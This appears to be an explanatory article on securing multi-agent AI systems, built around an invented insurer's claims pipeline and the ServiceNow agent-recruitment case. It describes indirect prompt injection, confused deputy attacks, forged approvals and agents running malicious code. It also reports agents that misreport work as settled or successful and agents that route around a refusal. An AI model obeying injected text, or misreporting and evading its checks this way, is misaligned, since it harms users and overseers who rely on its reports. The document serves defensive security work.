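# Security practices for systems built from several AI models: architecture, guardrail testing and validation

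## What a system of several AI models is and how it is attacked

A multi-model system is a product in which two or more AI models work on the same task or check one another. The models are usually large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. Companies combine them so that, for example, a small model can sort incoming mail cheaply while a larger one handles the hard cases, or so that a model that did not write an answer can check it. Combining models also creates security problems that a single chatbot does not have, because a stranger's text can pass through several models before it reaches one that can delete a file or send money.

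Many of the models in such a product run as agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool (a database query, an email, a payment order), reads the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop, so a model that answers once and stops does not count as one.

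The other parts have fairly settled names. An orchestrator is the model or program that divides a task and assigns the pieces to other models. A retrieval model searches a store of documents and returns the passages relevant to the question. A specialist agent does one kind of work. A guard model classifies text or actions as allowed or not. It is one kind of guardrail, which is any check that blocks or alters a model's input, output or action, including a few lines of ordinary code. A judge model grades another model's output, either in testing or while the product runs. When one model passes data or instructions to another, engineers call it a handoff.

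Counting participants is a better way to find the points where security can fail than counting models. *SoK*, a review of 197 works by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses this approach. Two agents that run on the same model make a multi-agent system if the output of one can affect the other, while a planner, a critic and a verifier that all work inside one agent do not.

### How the parts fit together

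In a fixed pipeline, a program sends the task through the models in a set order. Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, found this design in some customer-facing products. In these products, a router model reads a query and passes it with its whole context to one specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time.

Other products add guard models to a single working model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this in its "auto mode". Claude Almanac's *Auto mode* describes a probe that scans the output of the agent's tools and adds a warning when it detects hostile text, and a classifier, itself a Claude model, that screens the agent's actions. The mode is now the default on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

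When agents delegate to one another, a model decides during the task which agent gets which piece of work, and that agent may delegate again. Coding tools already start worker agents this way. Elsewhere the practice was rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect agents across business functions, although ServiceNow, a maker of workflow software, sells an orchestrator for this. Much of the research on delegating agents therefore concerns systems that most firms had not yet built.

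### An insurer's claims system

An insurer might, for example, use several AI models to handle household claims by email. An intake model reads each customer's email and attachments and writes a summary. A retrieval model finds the policy documents that apply. A triage agent reads both, classifies the claim and passes it to an assessment agent, which works out what the insurer owes and can order the payment. A guard model screens incoming emails and outgoing replies. The system combines three arrangements: a fixed sequence as far as the triage agent, delegation from the triage agent to the assessment agent, and screening of the whole system's inputs and outputs.

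The insurer is invented, but some real systems are similar. Allianz uses seven agents in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a planner that starts the work, agents that check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, a payout agent that sets the amount, a "cyber" agent that oversees data security and an audit agent that reviews the process. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that claims under 500 Australian dollars now take less than a day, down from about seven days. According to Insurance News, a human makes the final payout decision. The invented insurer has no such person, so a model's output can move money by itself.

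The insurer's system has five important trust boundaries, which are points where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who could have shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Email to intake model | Messages, invoices, photographs | Anyone with an email address |
| Document store to triage agent | Policy texts that the retrieval model found | Staff, brokers or suppliers who can edit the store |
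| Intake model to triage agent | A summary in the insurer's own format | Whoever wrote the email, at one remove |
| Triage agent to assessment agent | A request to assess and pay | Anyone who influenced the summary or the documents |
| Assessment agent to payment system | A payment order | Anyone who influenced the request |

The guard model checks the emails and the replies but none of the handoffs in between. The summary is the easiest boundary to overlook, because a stranger's claim looks like the insurer's own paperwork by the time it reaches the triage agent. Reid and colleagues, who also use a claims-triage agent as their example, suggest handing over named fields, such as a policy number and an amount, instead of a free paragraph, which leaves less room for other content to pass through.

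### The attacks

Most attacks on these systems exploit the fact that language models don't separate instructions from data. Databases do, so a programmer can force one to treat a customer's input only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's text in a single prompt and only predicts the next fragment of text. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

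Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is a user. For example, a claims clerk with access to the triage agent tells it to treat a friend's claim as already checked. In indirect injection, the text arrives in material that the model reads. For example, an honest customer forwards a roofer's invoice in which the roofer has hidden an instruction to approve the full amount. An injection in an ordinary claim email is also indirect, because the sender has no access to the system and only writes text that the intake model will process.

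A jailbreak targets the limits a model's makers trained into it. For example, a claimant might word a question so that the system explains how to fake water damage, which the model should refuse to do.

The confused deputy is an older idea from computer security, which Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) credit to Hardy in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. A less privileged party gets a more privileged component to misuse its legitimate authority. For example, the triage agent cannot pay anybody, but if the roofer's line survives into its handoff, the assessment agent, which can make payments, may order the payment. David C regards this as the better way to understand prompt injection generally. Programmers can repair a conventional confused deputy, but a language model is, in his phrase, "inherently confusable", so the designer has to limit the harm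 that the confusion can cause.

Attackers can also poison a component before any claim arrives. Someone plants a false clause in the insurer's document store, or tampers with a plug-in the insurer bought, and the insurer then mishandles every claim that relies on it. Errors can also cascade without an attacker. For example, the intake model reads an invoice for $1,200 as $12,000, the triage agent accepts the figure and the assessment agent pays it. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

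Longer chains are hard to police because each agent can look normal on its own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical help-desk agent that passes contaminated context to a billing agent. Inspecting either agent alone would reveal only routine tickets or routine refunds. But not every failure inside a chain is caused by the chain. To test for this, Yang and colleagues propose removing the connection between the agents and running the attack again. If the insurer's assessment agent would have obeyed the roofer's line when reading the invoice itself, the problem is ordinary prompt injection, and rearranging the handoffs will not fix it.

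It is less clear how often these attacks happen than the number of warnings suggests. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year running. Yet *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but outsiders cannot easily check it because thwarted attacks seldom leave a public trace. OWASP also has a separate list for agents. Its announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names an incident for six of the ten risks. The four without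 one include forged messages between agents and cascading failures, the two risks most particular to systems of several agents.

### Guard models and access rules

The insurer can use two different kinds of check against the roofer. One is a guard model, which gives each text a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the text is to be an attack, and blocks the text when the score passes a threshold that the developers chose. The model learned from examples, so it has to extrapolate to new wordings, and nobody can list in advance the texts that it will let through. Even if it always gave the same text the same score, the attacker could change the wording, so there is only some probability that the model will block a given attack.

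Repeated attempts can get an attack past a guard model that blocks most of them. If a guard model blocks 99% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A real attacker may do better by learning from each refusal. Adding a second guard model helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses.

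To enforce an access rule, the payment system compares the requester, the action and the amount with a list of permissions, without reading the email. If the assessment agent may pay up to $500, and only to the bank account on the policy, its request for $5,000 fails every time, whatever the roofer wrote. This is an example of least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes it a condition of good governance that an agent cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even when an attacker wholly controls its output.

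A fixed answer can be consistently wrong. For example, a fraudulent claim for $400, payable to the account on the policy, always passes the insurer's rule.

Safin and colleagues tested both kinds of check on a pipeline much like the insurer's: a supervising program, an agent that retrieves documents, a validator agent that approves or refuses, and an executor that acts on a database of emails. They ran a set of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times. In one attack they replaced the validator with a routine that forged its approval, and every unsafe task went through. When the executor required a signed approval and also compared each request with a fixed policy, no unsafe task went through, although the attacker still controlled the validator. The policy check was responsible for the improvement. In a single further run against an attacker who held the signing key, the signature check alone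 blocked none of the unsafe tasks.

In the main runs, the policy copied the labels the researchers used to grade the tasks, and the hand-written policy they tried afterwards agreed with those labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment is therefore decent evidence only that a rule can hold when the model upstream of it fails. It doesn't show whether an insurer could write the right rule for real, untidy claims, which is probably the harder problem.

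In their other attack, the researchers planted a forged approval in a document that the pipeline retrieved. The validator, a mid-sized model, approved none of the unsafe tasks, with or without the fixed policy behind it. It also refused about half of the harmless ones, which would still suit an attacker who only wanted to stop the insurer from paying anyone.

### Two measures

Describing that outcome requires two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve their stated goal. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that a guardrail blocks.

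attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted

false alarm rate = harmless inputs blocked ÷ all harmless inputs

Neither the attack success rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. For example, a guard model that blocks every email has a perfect attack success rate of 0% but a false alarm rate of 100%.

Claude Code's auto mode shows the trade-off between catching harmful actions and leaving harmless ones alone. Its classifier applies a quick filter and then a closer check. On Anthropic's figures, as reported by gu-log (2026), the quick filter alone would have stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. The closer check cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could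 plausibly be 10% or 30%. The 52 cases involved overreach without an attacker, of the sort Anthropic records in an internal log, such as an agent deleting branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction.

The same guard did far worse in a separate stress test. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. The testers had deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which is rare in everyday use. The two results do not contradict each other, because such rates depend on the actions attempted in the test. Anyone quoting a rate should therefore describe those attempts.

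An attack's measured success rate also depends on where in the system the tester counts. When Safin and colleagues forged the validator's approval, the attack bypassed the validator in 100% of trials. In the same trials, with the fixed policy in place, it produced an unsafe action 0% of the time. The insurer would have reason to repair the triage agent because of the bypasses, but the absence of unsafe actions would be a reason not to be alarmed about the money.

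Because attacks are rare, most of the emails a guard model holds back can be honest even when its false alarm rate is low. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of them hostile, and its guard model catches nine of the ten with a false alarm rate of 1%. It will also hold back about 100 honest emails, so the staff who check the quarantine folder will find about eleven honest emails for every hostile one. After a few weeks, they may well start releasing everything.

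## The joint guidance of six national cyber agencies, applied to an example system

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is guidance for organisations that build or run agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and with the cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The six agencies advise organisations to secure agents within their existing security programmes, as they would any other IT system, and to add measures for the ways in which agents differ.

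The agencies describe five kinds of risk. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its work requires. Design and configuration risks come from mistakes in setting the system up, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts. Behaviour risks cover anything an agent does that its developers did not intend, with or without an attacker. The agencies give the example of an agent that has to keep a system running and turns off security updates because they force a restart. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which can spread one agent's mistake to the others. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to an action and nobody can work out which of them caused it.

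These categories overlap a lot. In the agencies' example of a privilege risk, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To save effort, it gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show what appears to be normal activity by a trusted agent, so the organisation is slow to notice. This is a confused deputy problem, but the damage also depends on a configuration mistake (the single review), on the structure (the other agents' trust) and on logs that don't show who was responsible.

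The scenario is invented, like the others in the guidance. It closely fits the insurer from the previous section, because the insurer's assessment agent can order payments and acts on whatever the triage agent passes to it.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' broadest advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out the insurer's system. Household claims contain bank details and photographs of people's homes, and the assessment agent moves money. Even the intake model, which makes no payments, routinely handles sensitive material.

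This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which includes approval rules for "high stakes actions". The agencies do not define a low-risk task or explain who, if anyone, should use agents for high-stakes actions. Their conclusion supports a less strict reading, because there they recommend that organisations deploy agents in stages, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which leaves room to expand. On that reading, the insurer could begin with agents that sort claims and draft assessments while a person orders every payment, much as Allianz has a human make the final payout decision. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, and whether the process is needed at all.

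### Separating and isolating the agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations that go ahead with several agents separate them by function and strictly control the handoffs between them. They suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with delegation permissions that expire. The insurer's intake model is a reader and its triage agent is an orchestrator. Its assessment agent both works out what the insurer owes and orders the payment. To follow the advice, the insurer would split this agent into one that interprets invoices but cannot order payments and another that orders payments without seeing the invoices.

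The agencies also want a control wherever information enters or leaves the system, including during tool calls and data preparation. The insurer's guard model does not check the passages the retrieval model finds, the answers a plug-in returns or the payment order itself. The agencies expect input filters to reduce the common risks only partly, so the insurer would still need to limit what its agents can do even if it filtered every input.

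The agencies advise putting high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to the logs. In another of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support system and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation had not properly separated them. If the insurer ran its paying agent on separate servers with separate credentials, an intruder in the mail system could not reach it the same way. If agents also had no write access to the logs, nobody who took over an agent could erase the record. Isolation would do little against the dishonest roofer, because his instruction travels inside a claim, through a handoff that the insurer permits.

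The more relevant advice against the roofer is to have a second agent check each new task against policy before anyone carries it out. The agencies give this one line and do not discuss what the second agent should read. A checker that reads the roofer's invoice can be misled by the same hidden instruction, so the insurer would do better to give it only the proposed action, the amount and the relevant rule. Even then, an attacker may forge the checker's approval, as Safin and colleagues did with their validator, so the insurer still needs a fixed policy behind the checker.

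### Approval rules graded by stakes

The agencies recommend requiring more approvals as the risk rises. Several agents should have to approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person should also have to approve those with high stakes. This rule is easy to miss in a list of advice about third-party components. Elsewhere, the agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when an action needs a human, and that they should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

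The insurer might let a payment of up to $500 to the account on the policy go through if it passes the fixed limits in the payment system. A payment from $500 to $5,000 would also need approval from both the assessment agent and a second agent. Above $5,000, a claims manager would have to approve it too. A claims manager would also have to approve any payment to a new bank account, whatever the amount, because the insurer may never get that money back.

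A dishonest claimant would soon try two payments of $3,000 instead of one of $6,000. The insurer therefore has to apply the thresholds to the total for each claim, and probably to the total for each recipient over some period. A program has to calculate these totals, because an agent that rates the stakes of its own request can rate them too low.

The agencies do not specify how many agents should approve a request or whether all of them must agree, and the choice affects how many fraudulent requests are approved and how many honest ones are refused. Suppose each agent wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent requests and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones, and that the agents err independently. If two agents must both approve, the system approves 1% of fraudulent requests (0.1²) but refuses nearly 10% of honest ones (1 − 0.95²). If approval from two out of three agents is enough, it refuses only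 about 0.7% of honest requests but approves 2.8% of fraudulent ones. Agents that share a model may well make the same mistakes, in which case extra approvals help less than these figures suggest.

Adding a person creates another weakness, because that person may trust an agent's false statement. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the co-leader of OWASP's work on agents, gives an example. An attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, and the assistant then declares a supplier's payment safe because it has verified the policy requirements. The finance operator trusts this statement and approves a fraudulent payment. A claims manager who sees only the assessment agent's summary is in the same position. The manager needs the original invoice and the policy, and enough time to read them.

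### Modelling threats with MAESTRO

The insurer would still need to find the particular weaknesses of its own system, and the agencies recommend threat modelling for this. A team draws the system's parts and connections, works out what an attacker could do at each, and decides how to prevent it. The agencies point to two catalogues of threats, MITRE ATLAS and the publications of OWASP's GenAI Security Project.

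OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies OWASP's general catalogue of agent threats to systems of several agents. It uses the MAESTRO method (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) to work through three cases: expense claim processing, the ElizaOS framework for autonomous agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. According to *Case Studies*, part of a separate playbook based on the guide, these are plausible scenarios, not reports of incidents.

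Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He had compared six older methods and found each of them lacking for agents. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types, such as spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and tampering. Huang objects that STRIDE has no category for poisoned training data or for agents that affect one another. The objection is a little strong, since planting a false clause in the insurer's document store is surely tampering, and Huang himself accepts STRIDE as a starting point. His own method divides a system into seven layers, which at the insurer would look like this:

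1. *Foundation models* are the language models themselves. One of them might contain a hidden trigger that somebody planted in training.
2. *Data operations* cover the document store and the retrieval process, where an attacker could insert a false policy clause.
3. *Agent frameworks* are the software libraries that run the agents, and a tampered update could change how they all behave.
4. *Deployment and infrastructure* means the servers. An intruder might move from the mail server to the one that handles payments.
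5. *Evaluation and observability* includes tests, logs and monitoring. Someone who can alter the logs can hide a payment.
6. *Security and compliance* cuts across all the other layers. The guard model belongs here, and an attacker may learn which wordings it misses.
7. *Agent ecosystem* is the layer in which agents deal with users, business applications and one another, so this is where one agent could impersonate another.

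The team lists threats for each layer and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the servers, reaches a running agent, and uses it to put false data in the data store, which corrupts the next version of the model. The team then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans and implements controls, and keeps the threat list up to date. *Overview*, another part of the playbook, considers this process excessive for a single model with no tools or memory.

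Working through the layers helps a team check parts it would otherwise forget, such as the logs. It is less useful for tracing the roofer's instruction, which starts in an attachment, passes through three models and ends as a payment, because most of those steps fall within one or two layers. Huang also leaves prompt injection out of his threat lists for the seven layers and mentions it only later, under conversational agents. An insurer that works through the layers should therefore also trace each piece of outside text from where it enters the system to the last action it can influence.

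### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, is a shorter list of threats with standard names. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the ten risks in their announcement, and each could occur in some form at the insurer.

| OWASP's risk | What it could look like at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | The roofer's hidden line turns "assess this claim" into "approve it in full" |
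| Tool misuse and exploitation | The assessment agent uses its genuine payment tool to pay one invoice three times |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The triage agent finds the assessment agent's payment credentials in shared memory and uses them |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A plug-in that supplies weather reports starts returning instructions along with the weather |
| Unexpected code execution | An agent writes and runs a script because of text in an attachment |
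| Memory and context poisoning | A false clause in the document store distorts decisions for weeks |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An intruder sends the assessment agent a request in the triage agent's name |
| Cascading failures | A misread invoice for $12,000 passes from one agent to the next until the insurer pays it |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident summary persuades the claims manager to approve a false claim |
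| Rogue agents | An agent closes difficult claims to keep its processing times low and reports them as settled |

The evidence behind the entries varies. For goal hijack, Sotiropoulos describes EchoLeak, a flaw through which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data without the victim clicking on anything. Copilot used the victim's own permissions, so a check on permissions alone would have found nothing wrong. The insurer could be exposed to the same kind of attack if it relied only on access rules. For cascading failures, he gives only a constructed example, in which one security agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack and others shut down the network in response.

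### The insurer's threat table

The insurer can now name the main threat at each of its five trust boundaries and choose a control and a test for each. The table adds a sixth boundary, between the assessment agent and the claims manager, which exists only because the approval rules put a person there. The controls follow the advice of the agencies and of Sotiropoulos. All tests run on a copy of the system that cannot make payments.

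| Boundary | Main threat | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to intake model | Agent goal hijack | Guard model on text and attachments; no tools for the intake model | Plant harmless instructions in test emails and count how often they alter the summary; send honest emails to measure false alarms |
| Document store to triage agent | Memory and context poisoning | Few people may edit; a second person approves each change | Insert an unapproved clause and see whether the retrieval model still returns it |
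| Intake model to triage agent | Cascading failures | Named fields in place of free text; a program compares the amount with the invoice | Change $1,200 to $12,000 in the handoff and record which later step, if any, stops it |
| Triage agent to assessment agent | Insecure inter-agent communication | Signed messages; separate credentials for each agent | Send forged, altered and repeated requests |
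| Assessment agent to payment system | Tool misuse and exploitation | Fixed limits on amount, account and total per claim | Let the tester control the agent completely and request every forbidden type of payment |
| Assessment agent to claims manager | Human-agent trust exploitation | Original invoice and policy beside the recommendation | Mix false claims with confident recommendations into the manager's queue and count the approvals |

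In the payment test, a fixed limit should refuse every forbidden payment, and if even one gets through, the insurer has a bug to fix. The same standard applies to forged or repeated messages. The email test can't require that every attack be caught, because a guard model will always miss some. The insurer therefore has to decide in advance what attack success rate and false alarm rate it will accept. How high an attack success rate it can accept depends on the later controls.

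A signature proves that the triage agent sent a request and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the request is sensible. If the roofer's line ends up in the triage agent's output, the agent will sign it. *Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 talk at the security conference TROOPERS, recommends trusting a message from another agent only as far as the worst input that agent may have received. By that rule, the intake model's summary and anything the triage agent derives from it deserve no more trust than an email from a stranger.

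### Putting the controls into a running system

Even with a table of controls, the insurer's programmers must decide where in the software each check should go. If the agents come from different suppliers, they may have to decide this again for each one. The Agent Control Standard, which two employees of the security company Zenity coordinated at its launch in May 2026, is meant to solve this problem by defining hooks, which are fixed points in an agent's work where the software pauses and consults a policy. There are hooks for receiving an input, calling a tool, moving from planning to action, storing a memory, running code and starting another agent. At each hook, the policy can allow the step, deny it or modify it before it takes effect.

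At the insurer, one hook would fire when the triage agent calls the assessment agent, and the policy could remove any free text and let only the named fields through. Another would fire when the assessment agent calls the payment tool, and the policy could apply the limits on amounts. Existing policy software can already decide whether an agent may make a given payment, and the hooks determine when during the agent's work to consult it. Such software does not specify this itself, as Microsoft argues in support of the Agent Control Specification, a separate project with similar initials.

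The standard also extends existing log formats so that investigators can follow an action through several agents. It extends existing formats for software parts lists so that an organisation knows which models and tools an agent currently contains. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation, and presented it as a step from guidance "toward practical runtime enforcement". According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the main benefit is that an organisation could write a policy once and enforce it on agents built with different frameworks.

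A hook is only as reliable as the policy it applies, so a fixed limit is safer than a guard model at the payment hook. The payment system should also keep its own limits, in case an intruder calls it without going through the agent software. The standard is also new. Pillar Security, a founding contributor, describes adopting version 0.1.0. At launch, the part defining how agents prove their identity was unfinished, and the announcement contained no test results.

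### How good is the guidance?

The agencies list more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them. Advice to store logs efficiently appears in the same form as advice to stop agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's approval. A large bank might work through the whole list, but an insurer with two security engineers has to choose. The guidance gives it little help because the agencies do not estimate how much any practice reduces the number or cost of successful attacks.

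Other evidence suggests an order for at least the first few items. In Safin and colleagues' small experiment, a fixed policy at the point of action did more than any measure applied earlier. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications supports the same priority. Its compilers compared experts' rankings with incident data, and Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by OWASP, says the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than it should have. He concludes that organisations should first limit what a fooled agent can reach. Zenity sells products for this purpose, but the advice is also quick to follow, since the insurer can set a payment limit in an afternoon.

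Some evidence also supports restricting which agents may communicate. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes experiments called NetSafe, in which researchers fed false or harmful content to some agents in a network and measured how far it spread. Networks that scored better on a measure of their structure lost less performance under attack. It is unclear how much a short chain like the insurer's would gain.

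Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt mainly aim to find gaps in OWASP's threat-modelling guide. They propose 17 further classes of threat, and judge that the guide covers seven of them partly and ten not at all. Several would affect the insurer's new approval rules. A planning agent may force a task through despite a checking agent's objections. An agent may describe its work so confidently that the checker approves a faulty result. A checker may learn to accept whatever it receives, because the whole system scores better when tasks succeed.

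One of the proposed threats comes from the defences. When a filter cleans or rewrites a message between agents, it can drop a detail that the next agent needs. In one example, a firewall simplifies a database query, and the database returns wrong or even sensitive data. The same risk counts against replacing the intake model's summary with named fields. A customer may write that the roof had leaked for months before the storm, and if the form has no field for that, the information will not reach the triage agent. The insurer needs to test its controls on honest claims with awkward details as well as on attacks.

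The list of gaps is a weaker criticism than its length suggests. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt reason from research and examples and do not measure how often any of these failures occurs. Some of the failures, such as a planner giving vague instructions, can happen without an attacker, and OWASP could reasonably leave those to reliability engineers. Later documents have also filled some of the gaps. In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt objected that the guide ignores agents that inherit powers they should not have and treats a model's fabrications as isolated events. OWASP's Top 10 of December 2025 includes inherited roles under identity and privilege abuse and has an entry for cascading failures. It still has no obvious place for the agent that overrules its checker or the filter that loses a vital detail.

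The agencies acknowledge "gaps in agentic AI cyber security tooling and the immaturity of relevant standards", and they warn that existing catalogues of threats may miss attacks specific to agents. Forkast, a news site, reported in September 2026 that OWASP, the US standards institute NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation were each writing rules for agents without formal coordination.

In their harshest judgement, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that gaps in current tests can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Results can change after small changes in wording, and the tests reproduce only part of the conditions in which a system will work. This affects the insurer's email test most. If the guard model stops 95 of 100 planted instructions, a reworded set of 100 might produce a very different figure, so the insurer should repeat the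 test with new wordings before it relies on the result. Until tests improve, the agencies advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The insurer could, for instance, hold each automatic payment for a day so that it can still cancel the payment to the roofer.

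## ServiceNow's agents and the trust one agent places in another

The invented insurer decides in advance which agent may call which. ServiceNow's Now Assist, a set of AI tools for help desks and other office work, can instead look for another agent when one cannot finish a task alone. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed that someone with very few permissions could exploit this feature to obtain data that ServiceNow's access rules denied them.

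### How one ServiceNow agent recruits another

According to AppOmni, agents can recruit one another under three conditions, and ServiceNow's default settings met all of them. The language model has to support the feature, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and the software groups them automatically when a company deploys them to the same chat assistant. Each agent also has to be "discoverable", which it is by default once published. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* defines a discoverable agent as one that the assistant can invoke when the agent matches what a user types. In Costello's tests, text that an agent read in a help-desk ticket was enough to bring in another agent.

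Costello created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket containing an indirect prompt injection. Acting as an administrator, he then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, but another agent on its team could also create and change them. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's original ticket, where the low-privileged account could read them. In further tests, agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni does not report how many attempts failed, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how often it succeeds.

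The agents could do all this because they ran with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) confirms that an agent by default takes on the identity of whoever invokes it. This default prevents a junior employee from using an agent to see a restricted ticket that she could not open herself. It fails when the agent reads text written by someone other than the person who started the task. ServiceNow's access lists do not solve this problem, because they determine who may invoke an agent, not what the agent may do afterwards.

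Customers can instead give an agent a dedicated identity with fixed roles. ServiceNow explains that such an agent can complete a task even when the person invoking it lacks the necessary permissions. This is useful, but it also makes the agent a confused deputy that anyone allowed to call it could exploit.

### ServiceNow's answer and the safer settings

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and the company clarified its documentation. Costello seems to agree on the main point, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from default settings. Each default is reasonable alone, but together they let a stranger's text reach an agent with an administrator's powers. AppOmni reports that customers often do not realise that the software has grouped their agents.

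AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams that contain only the agents needed for one task, much as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise separating agents by function. An agent that summarises tickets then cannot recruit one that changes them. This is probably AppOmni's most dependable recommendation, because it works even when the first agent follows the hostile text.

The company also recommends "supervised mode" for any tool that changes records or sends email, so that a person approves each action. Customers should keep off the setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists that setting as off by default. Supervision would have given the administrator a chance to stop Costello's attack, but a request to update a ticket looks routine when the task concerns tickets.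 To recognize the attack, the administrator would need to see which ticket the new text came from.

AppOmni's last recommendation is to monitor what agents do and compare it with their original task. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, since it launched a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents that November (AppOmni, 2025). Still, ServiceNow's own emergency stop would be a poor substitute. By default it only issues a warning, and it detects agents that act repeatedly on at least 25 records, so the theft of one ticket would not trigger it.

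### Experiments on three agent frameworks

Costello examined one product by hand. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured a similar weakness in AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building systems of agents. The researchers ran each framework close to its default settings, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. In each run, a user asked the system to open a file or web page that contained hostile content. An attack succeeded if the system then tried to run a program that would have given the attacker control of the computer. The researchers tested three versions of the attack with two wordings of the user's request, running each combination ten times.

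Their main result is that a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, averaged across models, but these averages do not match the results they list for each model. For AutoGen, they appear to have swapped the averages for web pages and local files, and the individual results imply 67% to 77% for web pages. The choice of model made a larger difference than this correction. In MetaGPT, the web page succeeded in 90% of runs with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

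The same models often behaved safely on their own. When asked directly to run malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. But AutoGen systems built on GPT-4o ran the web page's code in 58% to 73% of attempts. For comparison, the researchers also tried three older prompt injections, which succeeded at most 1% of the time.

Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to the reports that agents send about their progress. An orchestrator uses these reports to choose the next step, and hostile content can distort them even when no agent is malicious. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some and a third agent ran it.

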